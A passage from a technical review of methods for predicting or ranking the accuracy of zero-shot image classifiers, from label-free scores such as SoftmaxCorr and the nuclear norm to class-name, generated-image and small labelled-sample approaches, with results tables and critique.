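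With $K$ equally common classes, the two useless models at the bottom of the table would score $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.71 for two classes but 0.03 for ImageNet's 1,000. SoftmaxCorr therefore can't be read as an accuracy, and scores for different class lists aren't comparable.

The temperature also affects the score. Multiplying the similarities by about 2.6 raises the confidence of the model in the third row from 70% to 90%, and its score from 0.81 to 0.98, without changing any predictions. Each zero-shot model learned its own temperature in training, so two models with identical predictions can get different ranks.

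Errors in the estimated class distribution can change the ranking too. Suppose A and B are equally common, but the large CLIP model estimates their shares as 70% and 30%. A perfect model then scores 0.93, while a model that confidently labels 70% of the images as A scores 1, although its accuracy can't exceed 80%. CLIP models are biased towards some classes, as described earlier, so SoftmaxCorr may favour models that share the estimator's biases.

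### Results on 262 models

Tu and colleagues tested SoftmaxCorr on 173 models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet and 89 zero-shot vision-language models, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP, BLIP and BLIP-2. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and true accuracy. "Reference accuracy" means accuracy on ImageNet's validation set, and ATC is the confidence-threshold method.

| Test set | Reference accuracy | Average confidence | ATC | SoftmaxCorr |
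|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.954 | 0.711 | 0.994 | 0.921 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.593 | 0.756 | 0.830 | 0.964 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.950 | 0.951 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.505 | 0.862 | 0.981 | 0.935 |
| ObjectNet | 0.619 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.963 |
| ImageNet-C, strongest blur | 0.637 | 0.816 | 0.937 | 0.961 |
| Average | 0.627 | 0.810 | 0.942 | 0.949 |

Reference accuracy ranks the models very well on ImageNet-V2 but poorly on the other sets, probably because supervised and vision-language models follow different linear trends between reference accuracy and accuracy on those sets.

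SoftmaxCorr and ATC are about equally good at ranking models. SoftmaxCorr's small overall lead comes from ImageNet-A, and over the other five sets ATC averages 0.965 and SoftmaxCorr 0.946. ATC is also ahead on a weighted Kendall's rank correlation that emphasises the top of the ranking (0.916 against 0.885). SoftmaxCorr has the advantage of needing no labels, whereas ATC needs a labelled reference set. On this evidence, someone who has such a set with the right classes has little reason to prefer SoftmaxCorr.

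ATC does worse when the reference set is a poor guide to the test images. For 65 CIFAR-10 models tested on very noisy images, SoftmaxCorr had a rank correlation of 0.931, compared with 0.219 for ATC and 0.051 for average confidence. On DomainNet, with models adapted to the new images, SoftmaxCorr had a rank correlation of 0.740, compared with 0.513 for ATC.

All the scores ranked models poorly on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset. SoftmaxCorr had the highest correlation, at only 0.42, while average confidence had 0.19, and ATC and reference accuracy had slightly negative correlations. Tu and colleagues suspect that the models rely on features that just happen to accompany tumours in the training hospitals. The estimated class distribution may also contribute, since it came from a general-purpose CLIP model that may recognise tumour tissue poorly.

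SoftmaxCorr was also tested on ObjectNet, whose classes have unequal shares, to see how much the quality of the class-share estimate matters. It still ranked the models well when the shares were estimated with a less accurate CLIP model, a ViT-H/14, but it did better with the true shares than with either estimate. This is a fairly mild test, because the weaker estimator is still a large CLIP model and ObjectNet shows ordinary household objects. For unusual images, it would be sensible to replace the plain average with one of the better estimators of class shares.

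Both parts of SoftmaxCorr contribute to its performance. On ObjectNet, ranking models by the full score gave a correlation of 0.963, compared with 0.881 for certainty alone (the sum of the diagonal of $C$) and 0.812 for how well the diagonal matched the class distribution. On DomainNet, the figures were 0.740, 0.412 and 0.139, respectively.

The score can become less reliable when it is computed on few images. On ImageNet-R, a random 1% of the images, or 300, was enough for a correlation of 0.913. But on CINIC, a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10, using only 1% of the images lowered the correlation from 0.821 to 0.596. On ImageNet-V2, using 3,000 of the 10,000 images, or about three for each of the 1,000 classes, lowered it from 0.921 to 0.862.

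A simpler method is to rank the other models by how often they disagree with the large CLIP model's predictions. The absolute correlation with accuracy was 0.75 on ImageNet-R, 0.38 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.02 on ObjectNet. Tu and colleagues explain that the result depends heavily on the large model's accuracy, but these figures are still surprisingly low. By the bound given earlier, if the large model is right on 80% of the images, another model's agreement with it is within 20 points of that model's own accuracy, and the accuracies in this pool probably span a much wider range. The test is worth repeating before ruling the method out.

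### What a pooled correlation hides

These ImageNet correlations all pool supervised and vision-language models. Tu and colleagues give no separate figure for the 89 vision-language models, and the pooled correlation can be high even when a score ranks those models badly. Suppose the vision-language models held the top 89 places in the true ranking, and a score placed them all above the 173 supervised models and ordered the supervised models perfectly. The overall rank correlation would still be about 0.96 if the score ordered the vision-language models at random, and 0.92 if it ordered them exactly backwards.

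The real results are more mixed than this, since the two groups overlap. But the calculation shows that the correlation can be 0.95 even when the zero-shot models are ranked very poorly, and someone without labelled training images has to choose from those models.

The pool is also unusually varied, ranging from small CLIP models trained on about 13 million image-text pairs to some of the largest models available at the time. Models this different are easy to rank, which raises the correlation. A user would more likely be choosing among a few strong models with similar accuracies, which are harder to rank, although a wrong choice among them also loses less accuracy.

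### The nuclear norm and unequal class shares

A later comparison covers 12 scores, with 180 ImageNet models and 90 vision-language models. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, sort the scores by whether they measure confidence, dispersity (how widely the predictions spread over the classes) or both. The best on average was the nuclear norm, which measures both and doesn't need a separate CLIP model to estimate the class distribution:

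$$\text{nuclear norm score} = \frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(N,K)\,N}}$$

Here $\lVert P\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of the prediction matrix. Singular values measure how far the rows of a matrix extend in different directions. If the model predicts only one class, all the rows are alike and only one singular value is above zero. If it makes confident predictions in every class, $K$ singular values are large. In the two-class example, confident and balanced predictions score 1, putting every image in A scores 0.71, and complete uncertainty scores 0.50. Swapping the two labels again leaves the score unchanged.

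The table gives average rank correlations for some of the scores. The WILDS column covers Camelyon17, iWildCam and DomainNet.

| Score | Measures | ImageNet sets | CIFAR-10 sets | WILDS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | confidence | 0.809 | 0.592 | 0.567 | 0.656 |
| ATC | confidence | 0.942 | 0.788 | 0.551 | 0.760 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | dispersity | 0.485 | 0.836 | 0.266 | 0.529 |
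| SoftmaxCorr | both | 0.949 | 0.886 | 0.701 | 0.845 |
| Nuclear norm | both | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.883 |

SoftmaxCorr is slightly better than the nuclear norm on the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 sets, so the nuclear norm's lead comes entirely from WILDS. One of the WILDS figures is uncertain. The 2024 study gives SoftmaxCorr a correlation of 0.420 on Camelyon17, but Deng and colleagues report 0.630. Both report 0.192 for average confidence, which suggests that they used the same models, so it is unclear why SoftmaxCorr's correlation rose. ATC's correlation also changed, from -0.111 to 0.111.

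On iWildCam, where some animals are far more common than others, average confidence had a correlation of 0.912, the nuclear norm 0.876 and SoftmaxCorr only 0.619. Deng and colleagues describe both combined scores as resilient to unequal class shares, but this result supports their claim only for the nuclear norm.

Rewarding dispersity is risky when the true classes are unequal in size. If there are two classes and 80% of the images show class A, a perfectly accurate and fully confident model has a nuclear norm score of 0.95. A model that confidently assigns half of the images to each class scores 1, although at least 30% of its predictions are wrong. Deng and colleagues thinned out some classes of ImageNet-C and checked how well each score still tracked one model's accuracy. Average confidence stayed reliable at every level of imbalance tested. The nuclear norm and SoftmaxCorr became less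 reliable once the rarest class had fewer than 0.4 times as many images as the most common one. Many applications have a much lower ratio, such as 0.11 when there is one cat for every nine foxes.

For a wildlife camera, then, average confidence is a useful check on the nuclear norm. If the two scores rank different models first, the class shares may be the reason.

### Following one model across test sets

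A score can also help estimate a model's accuracy if we fix the model and vary the images. Tu and colleagues ran three models, including CLIP's ResNet-50, on all the test sets in ImageNet-C. For each model, SoftmaxCorr and accuracy had a linear correlation above 0.95 and a rank correlation above 0.97. SoftmaxCorr could therefore replace the Fréchet distance in a regression like Deng and Zheng's.

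Deng and colleagues repeated this with other scores and other models, including two zero-shot CLIP models. They also used ImageNet-3D, whose corruptions, such as fog and motion blur, account for scene depth. The table gives the $R^2$ of a straight-line fit between score and accuracy.

| Score | CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet-C | CLIP ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-C | CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet-3D | CLIP ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-3D |
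|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.930 | 0.964 | 0.941 | 0.914 |
| ATC | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.973 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.890 | 0.910 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.970 |

SoftmaxCorr ranks different models well, but it follows the accuracy of a single CLIP model less closely than average confidence does. The nuclear norm does well at both tasks. It also followed the accuracy of a supervised ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C most closely of the three, with an $R^2$ of 0.967, compared with 0.734 for SoftmaxCorr and 0.543 for average confidence.

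All the sets in the table are damaged copies of the same ImageNet photographs, with the same classes in equal shares. Real shifts change more than that. Deng and colleagues tested a supervised DenseNet on natural shifts, and report that its nuclear norm scores on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet fell near the line fitted on artificial damage. Before relying on such a line for a zero-shot model, a user should repeat the test on that model. Each line also applies only to one model and one class list, so a new application needs its own labelled images to damage.

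### Ranking vision-language models among themselves

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Rank Pre-trained Vision-Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, tested the case that the pooled correlations leave open. They ranked only vision-language models, using unlabelled images and the class names. Their score, VEGA (Visual-Textual Graph Alignment), assumes that in a good model the images lie close to the right class sentences, and that classes with similar sentences also have similar images. It works as follows:

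1. Compute the text vector of every class sentence and the vector of every image.
2. Assign each image to the class that the model predicts for it.
3. For each image, compute the softmax probability of its predicted class with a temperature of 0.05, the same for all models. The average is the "node similarity".
4. Measure how far apart each pair of classes is, once by the cosine distance between their text vectors and once by the distance between their groups of images. The image distance also takes the spread of each group into account.
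5. Compute the correlation between the two lists of distances and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. This is the "edge similarity".
6. Add the two similarities.

(In the printed formula, step 4 uses cosine similarity for the text. That would reverse the sign of the correlation, so an implementation should use the distance, as the paper's introduction does.)

The tests used ten datasets, whose subjects include pets, flowers, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits and facial expressions. None is a shifted version of ImageNet. The candidates formed three pools: 31 CLIP models, 17 models from ten pre-training methods, and 100 combinations of ten CLIP models with ten prompt templates. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation and the average accuracy of both each score's top-ranked model and the most accurate model.

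| Candidates | Correlation, confidence | Correlation, VEGA | Accuracy of confidence's choice | Accuracy of VEGA's choice | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 CLIP models | 0.55 | 0.62 | 62% | 62% | 66% |
| 17 models, ten methods | 0.52 | 0.64 | 63% | 67% | 67% |
| 100 model-prompt pairs | 0.48 | 0.56 | 55% | 58% | 63% |

Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is usually smaller than Spearman's, so these figures can't be compared with the 0.95 above. Among the CLIP models, VEGA therefore ranks 81% of the pairs correctly, and average confidence ranks 77.5% correctly. Yet the models selected using the two scores are equally accurate on average, which is a good reason to report regret as well as correlation.

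Averages also hide some large mistakes. Among the 31 CLIP models, VEGA chose one with 58% accuracy on handwritten digits, while the best had 76%. On house numbers, its choice was ten points below the best, but on pets, textures and flowers, its choice matched the best accuracy.

VEGA's node similarity is average confidence, computed with the same temperature for every model. The paper's formula for the confidence baseline applies the softmax to the similarities without a temperature. This difference seems to explain most of VEGA's gain among CLIP models, where node similarity alone had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.55 for the baseline and 0.62 for the full method. Comparing class distances added more in the pool of 17 models, where it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.64. So for a shortlist of CLIP models, average confidence with a shared temperature is nearly as good as VEGA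 and much simpler.

Ding and colleagues don't compare VEGA with choosing models by their ImageNet accuracy. They call this a strong baseline but exclude it because computing the accuracy requires ImageNet's labels. For well-known models, however, the accuracies are already published, and we don't know whether VEGA chooses better than a user who picks the model with the highest one. The tests also omit SoftmaxCorr and the nuclear norm, so it is still unclear how well those two methods rank vision-language models among themselves. Deng and colleagues plot vision-language models separately from the other models for ImageNet-R and describe the alignment with accuracy as strong in both groups, but their tables contain only pooled correlations.

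The pool of 100 model-prompt pairs is closest to what a user of zero-shot classifiers faces, because the user has to choose both a model and a prompt. It was also the hardest pool to rank. VEGA's choice was on average five points less accurate than the best pair, and its correlation on the facial-expression images was only 0.11.

### Models that answer in words

Large multimodal models such as LLaVA combine an image encoder with a language model and answer questions about pictures. They can classify a picture if asked which of several objects it shows. They have no fixed list of class probabilities, so $P$ and the scores based on it aren't directly available. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Ranked from Within*, looked for a substitute in the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model writes.

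One of their best scores uses the least likely token. If $p_j$ is the probability the model gave to the $j$-th token of its answer, the uncertainty of the answer is

$$\max_j\,(-\log p_j) .$$

Averaging this over all the questions gives each model a score, and the model with the lowest score ranks first. The idea is that one doubtful word, such as the name of the object, can make the whole answer doubtful even if the words around it are easy to predict.

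The study covers 47 models, and its main comparison ranks 32 of them, from many developers, on nine sets of questions about science diagrams, charts, documents and everyday scenes. Token probabilities gave an average rank correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for accuracy on the other question sets, 0.63 for ATC, and 0.64 to 0.73 for scores based on how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question again. The scores based on variation don't require token probabilities, so they also work for models available only through a website or API.

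Accuracy on one question set often predicted accuracy on another poorly, even when both tested the same skill. Four of the sets test reading text in images, but the model ranking on one of them, OCR-VQA, had little in common with the rankings on the other three. Rankings agreed more between sets with similar questions than between sets with similar images. This suggests choosing a comparable benchmark by its task first and its image style second, though the evidence comes from question answering and the pattern may not hold for classification.

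Similar models were harder to rank on some sets. Among the remaining 15 models, all variants of LLaVA, the least-likely-token score had a correlation of 0.97 on TextVQA, where the models' accuracies differed by more than 20 points. On AI2D, which contains questions about diagrams, accuracies differed by only 4 points and the correlation was 0.29. Choosing the wrong model on AI2D could therefore lower accuracy by at most 4 points. Tu and colleagues also warn that developers could train a model to rank higher than its accuracy warrants. For any score based on confidence, making the probabilities more extreme would be enough.

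They compared their score with the simplest alternative, labelling 50 randomly chosen questions and ranking the models by accuracy on those. The table gives each method's rank correlation with accuracy on the full set.

| Question set | Type of answer | 50 labelled questions | Least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | multiple choice | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| MMMU | multiple choice | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| TextVQA | free text | 0.92 | 0.82 |
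| ChartQA | free text | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that the label-free score is more stable, but 50 labels gave the better ranking on two of the four sets. The labels also give a rough estimate of each model's accuracy, which no ranking score does. For a model with 50% accuracy, the estimate's margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Estimated differences between models are more precise, because all the models are tested on the same 50 images and a hard sample lowers every model's result.

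## Predicting accuracy from class names, generated images or a few labels

The label-free methods described so far need a collection of images from the intended use. Someone still deciding whether to install a warehouse camera may have only a list of classes, while someone who already has images can often label at least a few. The methods below are ordered from those that need only class names to those that need a few labeled images.

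### With class names only

Zohar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LOVM* (Language-Only Vision Model Selection), use captions as stand-ins for images. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions, but the offset between a picture and its caption is roughly constant. A classifier meant for images therefore works to some extent on captions too. The procedure is as follows:

1. The user supplies the class names, the task and the type of image, such as "satellite images".
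2. GPT-3.5 writes 50 long and deliberately confusing captions for each class, and a list of synonyms for each class name.
3. The candidate model's text encoder turns the captions into vectors. After adding random noise, the method classifies these vectors as if they were images and records the accuracy.
4. Further scores, called granularity scores, measure how close the classes lie to one another and how tightly each class's captions cluster. One of them is each class sentence's highest cosine similarity to any other class sentence, averaged over the classes.
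5. A linear regression, fitted on datasets where the accuracy is known, turns the scores into a predicted accuracy.

Without the noise, the models classify nearly all the captions correctly on many datasets, presumably because a caption tends to name its class.

Zohar and colleagues measured the true accuracy of 35 models on 23 datasets, with subjects ranging from car models to retina scans. To predict a model's accuracy on a dataset, they fitted the regression without any results for that model or that dataset. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, and the share of the five best models that appear in the predicted top five.

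| Scores in the regression | Error | Share of the top five found |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 22.0 | 45.2% |
| Accuracy on captions | 17.6 | 22.6% |
| Granularity | 14.3 | 25.2% |
| ImageNet accuracy and granularity | 14.1 | 46.1% |

The text scores indicate how hard a dataset is, which ImageNet accuracy can't do, but they add almost nothing to ImageNet accuracy when identifying the best models. Adding them raises the share of top-five models correctly identified from 45.2% to 46.1%, which is one more model out of 115 (five for each of 23 datasets). Choosing at random would identify 14%.

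An average error of 14 points is large, and the error varied widely between datasets. With all the types of score combined, it was at most 3 points on ten datasets and at least 20 on another ten, including 43 on flowers and 44 on guessing the country where a photograph was taken. Both groups include ordinary photographs, so a user can't easily tell in advance whether the error will be small or large.

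The error on a new dataset is probably even higher than 14.1 points. Zohar and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of their seven scores, and 14.1 points is the lowest error any of them gave on the same datasets used to compare them. Using all seven scores gave an error of 17.1 points. Some errors for single datasets, averaged over 35 quite different models, also round to 0.00, which is hard to believe unless errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

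Captions have a more basic limit under distribution shift. A user can tell the language model that the images come from a ceiling camera, and the captions can mention blur, but they can't reproduce the effect of blur on an image.

### With generated images

*Will It Zero-Shot?* (Robbins, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts accuracy from generated pictures instead of captions. GPT-4o writes varied captions for each class, and SDXL-Lightning, an open image generator, draws 20 pictures from them. If the user names only one class, a language model or WordNet can suggest others that are easy to confuse with it.

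They then compute two scores for each class. The consistency score takes a generated picture of class $i$, with vector $v$, and compares it with every other class $j$:

$$\text{consistency} = \min_{j\neq i}\,\cos\bigl(v-\bar v_j,\; t_i-t_j\bigr)$$

Here $\bar v_j$ is the average vector of the pictures of class $j$, and $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the text vectors of the two classes. The score is high if moving from class $j$ to class $i$ changes the image vector and the text vector in the same direction. Using differences cancels the offset between images and text, and taking the minimum selects the most confusing other class.

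A picture's silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is the picture's distance from its own class and $b$ is its distance from the nearest other class. Each distance combines the distance to the class's average picture with 2.5 times the distance to the class's text. Robbins and colleagues average the silhouette and consistency scores over a class's pictures, then add four times the silhouette score to the consistency score to get a compound score.

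The compound score was also computed with captions instead of images, to compare the two. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the actual accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/32 on the classes of a dataset. The last column uses a much simpler score, the share of generated images that CLIP classifies correctly.

| Dataset | Captions, compound | Pictures, compound | Pictures, share correct |
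|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (bird species) | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Car models | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Aircraft models | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Food | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| ObjectNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | -0.10 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Flowers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Pets | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| RESISC45 (satellite images) | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

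Images predict accuracy better than captions on eight of the ten datasets, equally well on flowers and worse on food. Robbins and colleagues say that the compound score beats the simple share on a significant majority of the datasets. But in their results for images, it does better on four datasets, worse on five and the same on one, so a user could use the simple share instead.

These correlations show which classes of a dataset are likely to have low accuracy, but not how accurate the model is overall. To estimate overall accuracy, Robbins and colleagues fit a regression that maps scores to accuracies, which their website uses. It predicts that CLIP recognises a spotted lanternfly, an invasive insect in the United States, 63% of the time among similar-looking insects and 78% of the time among endangered ones. They report no average error for such predictions, so it is unclear how far to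 trust them.

Generated images can also show the wrong thing. The generator drew storms for the aircraft "Tornado", so the score was low even though CLIP recognises the real aircraft well. It drew textbook apple pies, but many of the real photographs show deconstructed desserts, so the score was too high. In ObjectNet, a small rocking chair may lie sideways on a bed, so generated images of tidy chairs are a poor guide to accuracy. A user who looks at the generated images can catch the first kind of mistake and rewrite the prompt, but must know what the real images look like to catch the others.

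A mistake that the generator and the classifier share would be harder to catch. Suppose web captions often swap the names of two similar butterflies, the monarch and the viceroy, and both models learned the swap. The generator would draw a viceroy when asked for a monarch, and CLIP would call the picture a monarch, so the score would be high even though CLIP gets the real butterflies wrong. Robbins and colleagues did not test for this, but the risk is plausible because both kinds of model learn from captioned web images. They got similar correlations with a second generator, DALL-E 3, on four datasets, but that doesn't rule out the problem because DALL-E 3 may have learned from similar captions.

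### With one labelled image per class

A single real image per class at least shows what the images look like. Vorster, Maniparambil and colleagues (2026), in *Underrepresented in Foundation Model Pretraining Data?*, built a method on this, aimed at subjects that web data covers poorly, such as African food:

1. Take one labelled image of each class.
2. Have a language model that can read images (GPT-5-Nano) write a fitting caption, given the image and its label.
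3. Have a language model write five wrong captions, which describe other classes in the dataset that look similar.
4. Compute the image's similarity to the right caption and to the five wrong ones.
5. Compute its similarity to "a photo of a {class}" for the right class and for five randomly chosen other classes.
6. Feed the twelve similarities into a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small, to predict the model's accuracy on the whole dataset.

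They fitted the regression on 11 datasets and tested it on five others, using one model, a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M. The table gives accuracies and errors in percent. The last column is not from their work. It gives the average error to expect from using the labels more simply, by classifying as many random images as there are classes and counting the right answers.

| Dataset | Classes | True accuracy | Predicted | Error | Expected error from counting |
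|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Food | 6 | 38.2 | 41.2 | 3.0 | 16 |
| Beans (leaf diseases) | 3 | 39.8 | 26.1 | 13.7 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.7 | 76.4 | 15.3 | 7 |
| Caltech-101 | 101 | 89.3 | 84.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Food-101 | 101 | 83.8 | 74.4 | 9.4 | 3 |

The correlation between predicted and true accuracy is 0.96, but with only five datasets, its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Two of the datasets have low accuracies and three have high ones, so a method can get a high correlation just by telling the two groups apart. The average error is 9 points.

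The prediction is close to the actual accuracy for African Food, one of the two under-represented datasets. For Beans, the other, it is below the 33% that guessing among three classes would give, though it correctly indicates that the model is nearly useless there.

The wrong captions seem to help. Using the plain class sentences alone gave almost the same correlation (0.95) but raised the root mean square error from 10.4 to 15.0 points. Using the captions alone gave an error of 14.5 points. None of the five test datasets is a shifted version of ImageNet. The regression was fitted on 11 accuracies for one model and would need refitting for any other.

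The method is quick and cheap; the language-model calls for the six African dishes took 83 seconds and cost 0.6 cents. But the comparison with counting suggests it is useful only for short class lists. With 101 labelled images of food, counting the correct predictions gives a better estimate than the probe does, and needs no regression.

### With a small random sample

Counting right answers on a random sample works for any model and any kind of shift, and it provides a margin of error. If the model is right on a share $a$ of $n$ labelled images, the 95% margin is about

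$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} .$$

| Labelled images | Margin at 50% accuracy | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 5.9 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

A margin of $m$ at accuracy $a$ requires $1.96^2\,a(1-a)/m^2$ labeled images, so halving the margin takes four times as many labels. At 70% accuracy, a margin of 5 points takes 323 images and a margin of 2 points takes 2,017. If the accuracy is unknown, assuming 50% is safe because it gives the largest sample.

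The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model classifies all 50 images correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which most statistics packages include, gives a range of 93% to 100%.

The margin is also smaller if the user only cares about a fixed archive and not about future images. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) includes this correction, which multiplies the margin by $\sqrt{1-n/N}$ when $n$ of the archive's $N$ images are labelled. Labelling 400 of 1,000 archived images reduces the margin from 4.5 to 3.5 points.

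### Narrowing the interval with unlabelled images

A random sample may by chance contain too many easy images. The model's confidence on the unlabelled images can reveal this, and there are two ways to use it.

Stratified sampling prevents the imbalance before anyone labels anything:

1. Run the model on all the images and record its confidence in each prediction.
2. Divide the images into about ten groups with similar confidence, using k-means clustering.
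3. Draw random images from each group in proportion to its size, and label them.
4. Average the results. If $W_h$ is the share of images in group $h$ and $a_h$ the accuracy there, the margin is

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_h W_h\, a_h(1-a_h)} .$$

Stratifying gives each group its correct share of the sample, so differences in accuracy between the groups no longer add to the error. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the confident half of the images and 45% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 70%. With 100 labels, stratifying into the two halves cuts the margin of error from 9.0 to 7.5 percentage points. If the accuracies are 75% and 65% instead, the margin only falls to 8.9, because confidence is then only weakly related to whether a prediction is right.

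Prediction-powered inference corrects the imbalance after labelling, so it suits someone who already has a random labelled sample. Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply it to accuracy. Rearranged slightly, their estimate is

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\bigl(\text{mean confidence}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \text{mean confidence}_{\text{labelled}}\bigr).$$

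Suppose a model classifies 72 of 100 labelled images correctly, and its mean confidence is 83% on those 100 images and 80% on thousands of unlabelled ones. The labelled images were apparently a little easier than average, so with $\lambda = 1$ the accuracy estimate drops from 72% to 69%.

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the same formula as the difference of confidences, the earlier method that starts from a labelled reference set, but here the labelled images are a random sample of the new images. The estimate therefore needs no assumption about the shift, and it is right on average even if the model is badly overconfident.

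Poor confidence does reduce the benefit. The software by Boyeau and colleagues chooses the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance. With many unlabelled images, the best choice multiplies the variance of simple counting by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between a prediction's confidence and whether it is right. If $\rho$ is 0.7, about 51 labels do the work of 100. If $\rho$ is 0.2, it still takes 96. (Anyone who implements the interval from the paper should take the square root of the variance, which the printed formula omits.)

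Boyeau and colleagues found that, with the method, 100 labels were about as good as 150 for evaluating five supervised ResNets on ImageNet. Fogliato and colleagues tested zero-shot classification with a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B. The table gives the variance relative to simple random sampling, so 0.70 means that 70 labels were as good as 100. "Uneven allocation" means drawing more images from groups where confidence suggests accuracy is close to 50%.

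| Test set | Stratified by own confidence | Stratified with a larger model | Confidence correction, $\lambda = 1$ | Uneven allocation, own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| ObjectNet | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.95 | 0.59 | 1.06 | 1.38 |
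| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| PCam (tissue slides) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

Using CLIP's own confidence reduces the number of labels needed to estimate its accuracy by between a quarter and two fifths on most of the shifted ImageNet sets, but by almost nothing on ImageNet-A and the tissue slides. Users would most like help on these last two, because the model does badly there and its confidence barely separates right predictions from wrong ones.

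The column for the larger model uses the probability that a CLIP ViT-L/14 assigns to the class the smaller model predicted. This works much better, but a user who can run the larger model may prefer to deploy it, and would then need an even better model to stratify by. This approach makes most sense when the deployed model has to be small, for instance to run inside a camera.

Uneven allocation is risky because its theoretical advantage over proportional allocation depends on the confidence correctly indicating where accuracy varies most. On ImageNet-A, it increased the variance by 38%. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default. They also fine-tuned a supervised ResNet-18 on iWildCam and on a set of cell images, and found that stratifying helped less on out-of-distribution images than on in-distribution ones. Combining stratified sampling with the confidence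 correction brought virtually no further gain, so one of the two is enough.

### Comparing cost and error

The average error of counting is about 0.8 times $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $n$ is the number of random labels. We can therefore convert another method's error into the number of random labels at which counting would have the same average error. The last column of the table gives this number for a model with 70% accuracy. The comparison is rough because the errors come from different models and datasets.

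| What the user has | Method | Average error, in points | Equivalent random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | LOVM | 14 | 7 |
| Class names and an image generator | Generated pictures | not reported | – |
| One labelled image per class | One-shot probe | 9 | 16 |
| Unlabelled images | Average confidence, temperature fitted on synthetic images | 6 | about 35 |
| 100 labelled images | Counting | 3.7 | 100 |
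| 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones | Stratified sampling, variance ratio 0.70 | 3.1 | 143 |
| 400 labelled images | Counting | 1.8 | 400 |

If one label takes ten seconds, 400 labels take a little over an hour. For a warehouse with three classes, I see no good reason to use a label-free estimate instead. Labelling a random sample is also the only approach in the table whose error a user can calculate without results from other datasets. The labels can be reused to test every later model on the same images, and they show whether the model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

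Class-name methods are for deciding, before any images exist, whether a zero-shot classifier is worth trying. Even with an error of 14 points, a prediction of 30% or 90% helps with that decision, but a prediction of 65% does not. At that stage, generated images are more useful for finding pairs of classes the model confuses and for testing other class names.

Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images makes sense when labelling is slow or has to be repeated often. A pathologist may take minutes to label one slide, and a company with 500 cameras would need 200,000 labels to check each camera with 400. The company could instead compute the model's average confidence for every camera, then label a random sample of images from each camera where confidence has dropped. It should also sample a few cameras where confidence hasn't dropped, since a model can be confidently wrong.

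A few hundred labels are too few to measure accuracy on each of a thousand classes, so a user who cares about particular classes has to sample those separately. With 50 labeled images of one class and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 13 points.
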